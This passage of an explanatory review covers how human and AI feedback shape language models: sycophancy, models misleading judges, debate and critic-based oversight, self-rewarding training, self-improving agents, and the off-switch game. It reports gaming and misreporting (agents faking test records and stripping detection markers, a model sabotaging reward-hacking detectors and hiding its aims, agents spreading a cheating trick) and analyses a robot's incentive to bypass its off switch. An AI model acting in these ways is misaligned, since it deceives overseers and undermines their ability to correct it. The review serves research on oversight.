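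They also work out the smallest penalty on agreement that would keep training from increasing flattery, but they didn't test it, and using it would require software that can reliably tell agreement from mere politeness. Another of their suggestions, still a conjecture, is that ratings from independent people might produce less flattery, because someone who rates answers to their own question may share the misconception behind it.

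OpenAI ran into the problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main ChatGPT model, within days of release because it was too flattering. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. The update had done well in OpenAI's usual tests and in a trial with users, and the company released it even though some expert testers had said the model seemed slightly off. As in Shapira and colleagues' conjecture, people were rating answers to their own questions, but OpenAI had made several changes at once, so the case doesn't isolate the cause.

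Users may not notice when a model harms them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues had people discuss personal conflicts with either a flattering or a less flattering model. Those who talked to the flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. A company that trained its model on those ratings would make it worse for users.

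Preference ratings probably aren't the only source of flattery. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families, at different stages of training. Base models rarely dropped an answer because the user objected, but every later version did so to some extent, including those trained only on example answers. When the user named an alternative, most of these later versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Something in the example conversations may therefore teach models to give way before preference training begins.

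### Wrong answers that persuade

An answer can also win approval without flattering anyone if its mistakes are hard to find. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) by giving people between 3 and 10 minutes to judge answers to questions about a long text, or computer programs meant to solve a problem. RLHF made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.

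Some of the models' wrong answers cited invented or selective evidence, and some of their programs were harder to read but passed the simple tests a busy person might run. Rewarding the models for approval was enough to favour these habits, even though nobody had told them to deceive. With unlimited time, the participants would presumably have caught more of the errors, but companies pay raters by the hour, and on difficult work even an expert may run out of time to finish checking.

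### Are people and AI better together?

An obvious response is to give the human judge an AI assistant. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of how well people and AI perform tasks together, covering 106 experiments and 370 measured effects. It doesn't measure how human feedback affects a model in training.

On average, people working with AI did better than people working without it, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The result depended heavily on which was better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by about 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI outperformed people, adding a person lowered performance by about 0.54.

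A likely reason is that someone who is better at the task can tell when the AI's advice is bad, while a weaker person overrides good advice and accepts bad advice. Combining people with AI hurt performance mainly on decisions, such as classifying images. Combinations seemed to do better on creative work, but only about a tenth of the measured effects came from such tasks. The experiments also date from 2020 to mid-2023, before today's language models, so the averages may have changed. The dependence on relative skill seems more likely to last, which suggests that simply putting a person next to a superior system is not enough to supervise it.

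People may not keep checking. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on why it costs more to keep reviewers attentive as AI gets more reliable. Suppose checking an answer carefully takes a dollar's worth of effort, and the employer pays a bonus for each error found. A $20 bonus makes the effort worthwhile if one answer in 20 is wrong, but the bonus has to be $1,000 if only one in 1,000 is wrong. Bastani and Cachon suggest that systems should be predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people know where to look.

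### Learning from a weaker teacher

Perhaps a strong model can learn from a weak judge without copying all the judge's errors. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this with a small AI model in place of the human. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also trained the strong model on correct labels, to see what it could do with a perfect teacher. The share of the gap that it recovered is

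$$\frac{\text{strong model with weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model with correct labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

If the weak model scores 60%, the strong model trained on its labels scores 70%, and the strong model trained on correct labels scores 80%, the share is 10/20, or one half. A share of zero would mean the strong model had only matched the weak model.

The strong models usually beat their teachers, probably because they had already learned the relevant concepts from text and needed the labels, even faulty ones, only to indicate which concept was wanted. On language tasks, Burns and colleagues recovered nearly 80% of the gap between a GPT-2-level teacher and GPT-4 by encouraging the strong model to keep its own confident answers when it disagreed with a label. Results were worse for ChatGPT reward models, where ordinary training on weak labels recovered only about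 10% of the gap. This matters because RLHF depends on the reward model.

A strong model may also be more likely to learn human errors than a small model's errors. Random mistakes give it nothing consistent to learn, but it could easily pick up a simple rule such as "people prefer to hear that they are right". Burns and colleagues recognised this difference. They also noted that their models had read a lot of human text about the tasks, and such text may not exist for future problems beyond human ability. Anthropic has since used AI agents to look for better weak-to-strong methods.

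In *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Struber and colleagues found that strong models gained more from weak models whose knowledge differed from their own. They also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved. If that continues, a second AI system will be less useful for catching the first one's errors.

### Critics and debates

Developers can try to improve the judgments instead of hoping that the strong model ignores bad ones. Yang, Fu and colleagues note that people may need a model's help to find mistakes in work at or above expert level. In *Self-Critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues had models point out flaws in summaries, and people who had this help found about 50% more flaws.

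OpenAI applied the idea to programming in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). People inserted bugs into programs and described them, and OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to find such bugs. It caught more of them than paid human reviewers did. On naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. But it also flagged problems that didn't exist. People working with it flagged fewer of these false problems than it did alone, while catching a similar number of bugs. Unlike the people in much of the meta-analysis, they had a job they could do fairly well, which was to check whether a specific problem was real.

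Debate extends this by having two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a judge. Suppose one claims that a calculation of 1,024 lines is correct and the other disagrees. The second says which half contains the error, then which half of that half, and after ten rounds the judge has to check only one line. *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed the method, argued that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, so a weak judge could settle questions far beyond their own ability. That is probably true of calculations, but it's less clear for arguments that don't divide neatly, where a dishonest system could build a long case with a flaw that its opponent can't locate.

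*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Human judges were right 88% of the time with a debate and 60% without any help, while AI judges improved from 48% to 76%. A false claim is harder to sustain when an opponent can quote the story. Training or selecting the debaters to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate, which is encouraging because persuasion had the opposite effect in the RLHF experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues.

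However, the debaters' advantage was access to a story hidden from the judge, which they could easily share by quoting it. A judge who lacks skill needs a different kind of help. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues studied both situations with AI judges in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024). The judges did better with debate than with a single adviser assigned at random to argue for a right or wrong answer. When a text was hidden from them, they also did better with debate than with no help, but that second comparison gave mixed results on mathematics, logic and other tasks without a hidden text.

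*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Engels, Baek and colleagues, examines how quickly oversight weakens as the gap in ability grows. The researchers had AI models play oversight games and rated them on an Elo scale. When the overseen system was 400 points stronger than its overseer, the overseer succeeded about 52% of the time in debate and between 9% and 14% of the time in three other games, one of which involved finding a hidden flaw in a program. These numbers depend on how the games were designed, but they vary so much between games that it is unwise to assume a method that works on one task will work on another.

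### Judges that follow written principles

Developers can also remove people from most of the comparisons. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) starts with a short list of written principles, such as choosing the less harmful response. A model criticises its own answers according to a principle, rewrites them, and trains on the new versions. A model then compares pairs of answers using the principles, and its choices train a reward model. This became known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. The resulting model was less harmful than one trained with human harmlessness ratings, and less inclined to refuse without explanation. But the AI judged only harmlessness, and Anthropic still used human comparisons for helpfulness.

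Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google compared the two kinds of feedback more directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). For summaries, people preferred the model trained on AI feedback to one trained on neither kind 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the model trained on human feedback, and they liked the two equally in a direct comparison. In a harmlessness test, 88% of answers were harmless after training on AI feedback, against 76% after training on human feedback. So AI judges could match paid raters on these tasks at a much lower cost. But people still judged the results, so the experiment can't show whether AI feedback helps where human preferences are wrong.

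Shapira and colleagues see flattery as a reason to use written rules and AI oversight instead of human raters. A rule to correct false claims does make the aim explicit, but the reward models in the team's tests were themselves AI judges, and they had learned in training to favour agreement. An AI judge also applies its own interpretation of a principle, so a policy can over-optimise against it as it can against any other reward model. Yang, Fu and colleagues likewise treat AI judges' scores as stand-ins for what people want.

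Anthropic's 2022 list had 16 principles for comparing answers, and the company's researchers admitted choosing them in a fairly ad hoc way. *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, is much longer and explains why Anthropic wants the behaviour it describes. Anthropic says that Claude uses it to produce training material, including rankings of possible answers. People have therefore moved from judging answers one at a time to deciding what a good answer is. An error in the written principles can affect every comparison, but outsiders can read them and object.

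People also have to decide whether the AI judge is any good, which takes cases whose right answers they know. They can hide bugs in programs, as OpenAI did, or use questions that experts settled slowly and with full access to the evidence. A few hundred such cases cost far less than millions of ratings, but they are hardest to find for the problems where a system is furthest ahead of its judges.

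## What happens when a system sets its own tasks and rewards?

A system that sets its own tasks and rewards often improves at first, sometimes as much as it would with an answer key. With enough training, though, its reward can keep rising while its real performance falls. This decline is most common when the reward depends only on the system's own evaluation of its work, and is less of a problem when something independent, such as a program that runs the code, checks the work.

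### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Test-time reinforcement learning rewards a model for matching its own most common answer. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had models write 64 answers to each question, then trained them on 32 of those answers.

The researchers trained models on the test questions without giving them the answers. A mathematics model with 7 billion parameters improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, and its average over four tests rose from 31.1% to 54.9%. But its score on GPQA, the science test, fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Another model, which had solved 0.8% of the AIME problems before training, solved none afterward.

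A question with two possible answers shows when the method should work. Suppose a model makes nine independent attempts and each is right 60% of the time. The chance that the majority is right is

$$\sum_{k=5}^{9}\binom{9}{k}(0.6)^k(0.4)^{9-k}\approx 0.73$$

If each attempt is independent and right 60% of the time, the majority of nine attempts is right about 73% of the time. If each attempt is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 27% of the time. With 99 attempts, these figures become about 98% and 2%. Extra attempts therefore strengthen whichever tendency the model already has.

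Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a limit for a whole set of two-answer questions. Let $\alpha$ be the share of questions that the model gets wrong more often than right, $m$ the number of attempts, and $\gamma$ the smallest distance between its chance of being right on any question and one half. The vote's average error rate then satisfies

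$$|\text{error rate} - \alpha| \le e^{-2m\gamma^2}$$

If $\alpha$ is 20%, the error rate approaches 20% as the model makes more attempts. It's impossible to tell from the votes which questions make up that 20%, because a wrong majority can be as large as a right one. Wang and colleagues therefore work on the other source of error, close votes that another set of attempts might have reversed. Their method makes more cautious updates on those questions and matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 settings.

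Training on the votes then makes the model more certain. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, calculated what would happen if training ran to completion after each vote. Each round would multiply the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, as in the formula for preference training. With a penalty weight $\beta$ of 1, an answer that starts at 60% rises to 80%, then 92%, then 97%, whether or not it is correct. Real updates go only part of the way in each round, but if the majority answer never changes, the model eventually gives it every time.

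This makes it surprising that Zuo and colleagues' models ended up more accurate than the original models' majority votes. One reason may be that practice on one question also changes answers to others. In one experiment, He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of six problems, rewarding it for confidence. Its highest-reward answers to these problems were mostly wrong, but its answers to two problems it had not trained on still changed from wrong to right.

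A wrong vote can also produce mostly correct rewards. Suppose eight attempts at the exercise about multiples of 3 or 5 give 53 twice and six other wrong numbers once each. The vote picks 53, which is wrong, but six of the eight rewards are still correct because the other six answers are also wrong and get zero.

### How long the gains last

He et al. trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on about 17,000 mathematics problems. In one run they rewarded answers that matched the majority of the model's own answers, and in another they rewarded answers that matched the answer key. Early on, the model trained on majority votes scored as well as the other, or slightly better, on three competition tests. Then its answers agreed with each other more and more while its accuracy fell. Different settings delayed the collapse, but even the most stable combination lasted only about 1,000 steps, or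 roughly four passes through the problems.

Other rewards based on the model's own confidence failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of a whole answer led to very short answers, because each extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low uncertainty at each word led to repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports an extreme case. After 846 steps of training on science questions with rewards based on majority votes, a model gave the final answer 0 both to a question about dissolving sugar and to one about a spinning wheel. Its working for the first contained the correct answer, 68.4 grams. But all its attempts ended in 0, so they matched the majority vote and earned the full reward.

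In He and colleagues' experiments, models trained on 32 or 128 problems remained stable for 600 steps, while those trained on 512 or more collapsed. One model even improved on other tests after training on 32 problems whose majority answers were almost all wrong. The researchers think a small set changes the network only locally. This may explain part of *TTRL*'s success, since AIME 2024 has only 30 problems.

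How long a model trains before collapsing also depends on the starting model. A base model from the Llama family collapsed by step 40, while a Qwen model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning lasted the whole run. Across seven models, those that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary training with correct answers. Developers could use a short run without answers to choose a model for a longer run with them. The version of this test that He and colleagues ran used less than a fifth as much generated text as training all seven models with correct answers.

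Average scores can hide a lot of damage. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed individual problems through training. Over three models and two tests, the models could already reliably solve 44.5% of the problems before training. They got worse on 21.6% and newly learned only 0.7%. The results for MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, show how much this depends on the model:

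| Model | Score before (%) | Score after (%) | Problems made worse (%) | Problems newly learned (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 43.9 | 52.1 | 53.8 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.2 | 81.0 | 13.8 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.9 | 89.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The Llama model got worse on more than half of the problems, but its overall score rose by 8 points, so its gains on the rest must have outweighed the losses. The Qwen3 model gained much more with almost no losses, mainly because it became consistent on problems it could already solve some of the time. Most of the gains that Yue and colleagues measured were also of this kind.

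They also found a warning sign that can be detected without an answer key. Early in training, a problem's majority answer often changes from one step to the next. On problems the model ends up getting wrong, the right answer is the majority at some of these early steps before a wrong one permanently replaces it. The changes stop before test scores fall, so software can detect when they stop and reduce or skip updates on the affected problems. With these measures, the share of problems on which the Llama model got worse fell from 60.2% to 28.0%.

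#### Adding a second check

A model is less likely to settle on a meaningless answer if its answers have to be consistent in more than one way. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compares a model's answers to a question with its answers to a reworded version. On three Qwen models, voting accuracy fell sharply with ordinary majority voting but remained stable with this method. But rewording doesn't help when a misconception affects the answers to both versions.

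He and colleagues had models check their own work on a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. Finding the combination is hard, but checking it takes only arithmetic. At around step 200, the model began to exploit its own checker, making the rewards less accurate, but they recovered and the model kept improving. A version that already followed instructions well rose from just over 60% to more than 80%. Researchers still disagree about when training without answers works, as *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) points out, but it seems to help considerably when checking is easier than the task.

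### Systems that write their own problems

A model eventually stops learning from a fixed set of problems, so some systems write new ones as they improve. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one language model both proposes and solves tasks about short computer programs, and training rewards it for both. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains that the environment validates each task and produces a correct solution before the solver sees the task.

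Suppose the proposer writes a program that doubles a number and adds 3, and chooses 5 as the input. The computer runs it and gets 13. The solver might then have to predict the output from the program and input, or find an input that gives 13. In a third kind of task, it sees several inputs with their outputs and has to write the program.

The proposer earns nothing if the solver always or never succeeds. Otherwise, its reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, so a task that the solver completes once in eight attempts earns 0.875. This favours the hardest tasks that the solver can still do, whereas R-Zero, the challenger-and-solver system introduced earlier, favours questions on which half of the solver's answers agree. If $p$ is the share that match the most common answer, R-Zero's challenger earns

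$$1 - 2\left|p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

less a penalty for repetitive questions.

The Absolute Zero model with 7 billion parameters averaged 50.4% on tests of programming and mathematics, compared with 40.2% before training. The best model of similar size in its developers' comparison had trained on 57,000 problems from human sources and averaged 48.6%, though it was slightly better at mathematics, 41.6% to 39.1%. It had started from a different base model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of self-written tasks. But it shows that a model trained on tasks it wrote itself can match one trained on human-written problems, at least where a computer can check the answers by running code.

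R-Zero, which has no such check, also improved its models. Three rounds raised a 4-billion-parameter model's scores by about 6.5 points in mathematics and 7.5 points in general reasoning. But as the questions got harder, the accuracy of the solver's majority answers fell from 79% to 63%. The reward contributes to this problem because the challenger gets the highest reward for questions that split the solver's answers, and a majority vote is least reliable on those questions.

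The questions can also become narrow. R-Zero's repetition penalty compares wording, so a challenger could write a hundred differently worded problems that all need the same calculation. Yang, Fu and colleagues warn that the question-writer, the solver and the marker can adapt to one another while performance on independent tests stalls. Some newer systems therefore use other rewards. CPMobius, from 2026, rewards a "coach" for changes in a "player's" performance, as He and colleagues explain, so a difficult question brings the coach little reward unless practising on it helps the player.

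A small amount of human material may work as well as a much larger amount. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), Yu, Liang and colleagues used a small set of human-written examples to guide the question-writer in a similar system, R-Few. The solver trained on a mixture of human-written and machine-written questions. With 8 billion parameters, it scored 3 points higher in mathematics than R-Zero and performed about as well as a model trained on 20 times as much human-labelled data. People still influenced what the system practised but had to write far fewer exercises.

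### Does training on machine-made data ruin a model?

He and colleagues use "collapse" to mean a breakdown within one training run, but "model collapse" usually means a slower decline over generations of models that learn from each other's output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues described it in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (2024).

The basic problem is sampling. Suppose a model learns the average and spread of people's heights from 100 measurements, then generates 100 new heights for the next model to learn from. Very tall and very short people are rare, so some samples will miss them, and the next model can't recover what its data lacks. With the standard estimate of variance, which divides by the number of measurements, the expected variance after $k$ generations is

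$$\left(1-\frac{1}{100}\right)^k \sigma^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance at the start. After 100 generations, about 37% is left. The average drifts as well, because each model inherits the previous one's errors and adds its own.

Shumailov and colleagues found a similar decline when they trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained the next one on its output, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture led to a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. When they kept 10% of the original text in each round, the decline was much smaller.

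The main experiment replaced all the human text with machine text in every generation, which few developers would do. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues tested a more realistic arrangement in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). They kept the original data and added each generation's output to it. For linear regression, a simple method of fitting a line to data, they could calculate the error exactly. If $c$ is the error after one round on real data, the error after $n$ rounds is

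$$E_{\text{replace}} = c\,n, \qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = c\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \le \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,c$$

After ten rounds, replacing the data makes the error ten times as large. Accumulating it makes the error about 1.55 times as large, and never more than about 1.64 times the original, however many rounds follow. In experiments with language models, images and molecules, errors also grew when the researchers replaced the data and stayed limited when they accumulated it.

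Keeping the original data prevents a runaway decline, but machine-made data may still be worse than more human data. In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues found that even 1% of machine-made data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. They define collapse more strictly, as a failure to keep improving, so their result doesn't contradict the limit Gerstgrasser and colleagues derived.

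Despite these two results, a system can learn mainly from its own work. AlphaGo Zero did so because the rules of Go determined the winner of each game, which gave the network information it didn't already have. A proof checker also adds information when it rejects faulty machine-written proofs. The danger is greatest when a model's unchecked output becomes the next model's only source of knowledge.

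### Programs that evolve

A system can improve a program directly by changing it, testing the result and keeping what works, instead of training a network on new examples. AutoML-Zero made random changes. In AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, language models propose the changes.

To use AlphaEvolve, a person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes code to score the results. AlphaEvolve selects earlier programs from its collection and gives them and their scores to a language model. The model suggests edits, and AlphaEvolve runs each new program and adds the promising ones to the collection. It also keeps some lower-scoring programs that differ from the current best one, because further edits to the best one may not improve it.

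AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best for this kind of method was 49, from applying a 1969 procedure twice. Software can divide a large grid into 16 blocks and then divide each block again, so the saving compounds at every level. After ten levels, the new method needs about 19% fewer multiplications. Within about a month, the mathematicians Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic published a version that doesn't need complex numbers.

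The system also worked on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about three quarters of them and improved on it for about a fifth. Inside Google, it found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. It also made one part of the software for training Gemini, Google's main language model, 23% faster, which shortened Gemini's total training time by 1%. Since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, this is a small example of an AI system helping to build its successor. Anyone can check the multiplication method, but the figures for the savings inside Google come from the company itself.

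A system's results depend on the code that scores them. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and found that it was very good at exploiting mistakes in their scoring code. For instance, if the code was too forgiving about rounding errors, the system might find an "answer" that existed only because of those errors. The mathematicians had to write stricter checks, so some of their work moved from solving problems to judging solutions.

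*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that also trains the language model during the search. The researchers trained an open model on its attempts at a single problem, giving most of the credit to the best attempts. The method improved slightly on AlphaEvolve's result for a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and produced code for graphics chips that ran up to twice as fast as the best earlier entries. The researchers can accept a model that gets worse at everything else because only the best result matters here. They report that the method costs a few hundred dollars per problem, but it still needs a reliable score.

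#### Agents that rewrite their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues described in 2025, evolves a coding agent, meaning a language model together with the software that lets it read files, run programs and make several attempts at a task. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so the Darwin version tests each change on programming tasks instead.

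The system starts with one agent. In each round, it picks an agent from its archive, with higher odds for those that score well and have few descendants. The chosen agent analyzes its own failures and edits its own code, and the new version joins the archive if it can still edit programs. The underlying language model does not change.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. On a test with several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better tools for viewing and editing files and learned to produce several solutions and pick the best. Many of these changes also helped when the researchers switched to a different language model. Human engineers were adding similar features to coding agents at the time, so the search may have been more useful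 for saving engineering work than for finding ideas that people would have missed. A full run took about two weeks.

Progress was much slower when the researchers always built on the latest version instead of keeping an archive, because one bad change could hold back everything after it. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025) adds that an agent's score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be, and chooses agents partly by how well their descendants have done. *Hyperagents* (2026) also lets agents change the procedure that proposes improvements, which people had written for the original system.

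Zhang and colleagues also reported that some agents claimed to have run tests they had never run, and even wrote fake records of the results. The researchers asked the system to fix this and added markers to the records so that software could detect the fakes. One agent then got a perfect score by removing the markers, against its instructions. The researchers noticed because they could trace every change in the archive and compare it with the previous one.

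### When cheating spreads

Researchers use the term reward hacking for earning a high reward in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, a program meant to sort any list could store the answers to the three lists in its tests. It would get full marks but fail to sort other lists. The risk exists wherever raising the score is easier than improving the work, whether a person, a model or a piece of software assigns the score.

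Cheating can also spread among systems that work together. Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment with a hundred AI agents at a simulated mathematics conference. One agent used a trick to get credit for empty proofs, and other agents adopted it. Some agents complained, but people didn't read the complaints until the contest was over. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in an incident that began with agents "cheating on a cyber test", according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

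Learning to cheat at one task can change how a model behaves on others. Anthropic's MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. At the same point in training, it also began to show more deception, cooperation with malicious users and sabotage in tests, although nobody had trained it to do so.

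When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, the model tried to sabotage the code in 12% of runs. In about half of its responses to simple questions about its goals, its private reasoning included plans to appear well-behaved while hiding other aims. The researchers had taught it the tricks and chosen tasks with known weaknesses, so these rates don't measure how often ordinary training leads to such behaviour. But the tasks came from Anthropic's real training, and the result shows that a faulty reward can do harm well beyond the task it was meant for.

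The most direct remedy is to fix the tests so that cheating earns no reward. This also prevented the wider misconduct, but it requires developers to find the weaknesses first. Ordinary RLHF was less successful. It made the model behave well in conversations like those used in the training, but the model still misbehaved on longer tasks with tools. This may be worse than an obvious failure, since a developer who tested only conversations would think the problem had gone. Using more varied situations in the safety training worked better.

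The most surprising remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. It still cheated almost every time, but its misconduct elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. The researchers think the model had learned from human writing to associate cheating with other bad behaviour, and that permission broke that association, much as bluffing in poker doesn't turn someone into a liar. Anthropic said it had begun using this method to train Claude. The method limits the damage from weaknesses that developers have missed, but the programs still don't work, and someone has to discover that before anyone relies on them.

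## When should a system defer to a person?

A system should leave a decision to a person when the harm the person would prevent outweighs what is lost by waiting and by wrongly blocking good actions. This depends on how accurate the person and the system each are, and on how much harm a mistake would do. If a bad action would do far more harm than a good one would do good, it can make sense to ask a person even if they are wrong more often than the system.

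### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues describe a robot that aims to do what is best for a person but isn't sure how much a particular action would be worth to them. The robot can act at once and bypass the person, for example by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce its plan and wait for the person to either allow the action or switch the robot off.

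Let $U$ be the action's value to the person, and suppose the person always allows helpful actions and stops harmful ones. Waiting is then worth the left side of this formula, and the robot's best choice without the person is worth the right side:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

Waiting for the person's decision is never worse for the robot than acting without it, because the person switches the robot off only when the action would do harm, which the robot also aims to avoid. If the action could help or do harm, waiting is strictly better. This advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more certain and disappears once it knows which choice is right. Then any chance that the person will make a mistake gives the robot a reason to bypass them.

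A machine could resist being switched off even if it has no instinct for self-preservation. A robot whose only aim is to fetch coffee can't fetch any while it is off, so if it is certain about that aim, it has a reason to protect itself.

The argument also requires the person's choice to depend on what the action is worth. If lightning switched the robot off at random, waiting would be worth an average of acting and stopping, which can't beat the better of the two. For beliefs that follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated how much better waiting is than the robot's best alternative:

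$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the chance that the person allows an action worth $U$, and $\pi'$ is how steeply that chance rises with $U$. $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. If the person's choices hardly depend on $U$, the first term is close to zero and the robot does better on its own. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the calculation to other beliefs and other kinds of human error.

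### How accurate does the person have to be?

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability $p$ and −10 otherwise, and the person misjudges either kind with probability $e$. Acting at once is worth $10(2p-1)$ on average. If the robot defers, it gains 10 when the person allows a good action and loses 10 when they allow a bad one, so deferring is worth

$$10p(1-e) - 10(1-p)e = 10(p-e)$$

Deferring beats acting when the person's error rate, $e$, is below $1-p$, which is how often the robot would be wrong if it always acted. The more accurate of the two should therefore decide. This fits the experiments in which adding a person to an AI system that was better than the person lowered performance.

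With $p = 0.6$, acting is worth 2, while deferring to someone who is wrong 10% of the time is worth 5. Deferring is better as long as the person is wrong less than 40% of the time. With $p = 0.95$, acting is worth 9 and deferring to the same person is worth 8.5. Deferring would then be better only if the person were wrong less than 5% of the time.

If waiting for the person also carries a penalty $c$, the limit on their error rate falls to $1-p-c/10$. At $p = 0.95$, a penalty of 0.3 lowers the limit from 5% to 2%, and with a penalty of 0.5, waiting gains nothing even if the person never errs. At $p = 0.6$, a penalty of 0.5 lowers the limit only from 40% to 35%. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also includes a penalty for deferring, and shows that deferring to a fallible person is never the best choice for a machine with no uncertainty.

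Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has a clear task and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so the car shouldn't have an off switch that the toddler can use.

All of this assumes that the robot's estimate of $p$ is accurate. Suppose the person is wrong 20% of the time. A robot that puts $p$ at 0.95 when it is really 0.6 will act and get 2, instead of the 4 it would get by deferring. A robot that puts $p$ at 0.6 when it is really 0.95 will defer and get 7.5 instead of 9. Making a machine doubt itself more than the evidence warrants therefore lowers its expected payoff, and in simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues the loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from. Training can also make a model's confidence less accurate, as RLHF did with GPT-4.

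### When a mistake is very expensive

Now suppose a bad action loses 1,000 instead of 10, and the robot is still right 95% of the time ($p = 0.95$). Acting at once then loses 40.5 on average. Deferring gains $9.5 - 59.5e$ on average, where $e$ is the person's error rate, and this is positive while $e$ is below about 16%. Above that, the best choice is to do nothing. So it can be right to ask a person who makes three times as many mistakes as the robot, because when the robot defers, an action does harm only if the robot proposes a bad one and the person fails to stop it.

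For a gain $G$ and a loss $L$, deferring is the best of the three choices when

$$\frac{e}{1-e} < \min\left(r,\frac{1}{r}\right), \qquad r = \frac{pG}{(1-p)L}$$

The ratio $r$ compares the expected gain from acting with the expected loss. When the two are equal, a person is worth asking if they are right more than half the time. If the robot in the last example were right 99.9% of the time, acting would be better than doing nothing, but deferring would be better still as long as the person was wrong less than about 9% of the time.

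The kind of mistake a reviewer makes also matters. With the robot at 95%, a cautious reviewer who blocks half of the good actions but misses only 1% of the bad ones is worth 4.25 on average. A lenient reviewer who never blocks a good action but misses 20% of the bad ones makes things slightly worse than doing nothing. So when stakes are high, a reviewer's overall accuracy can mislead us about whether the review is worthwhile.
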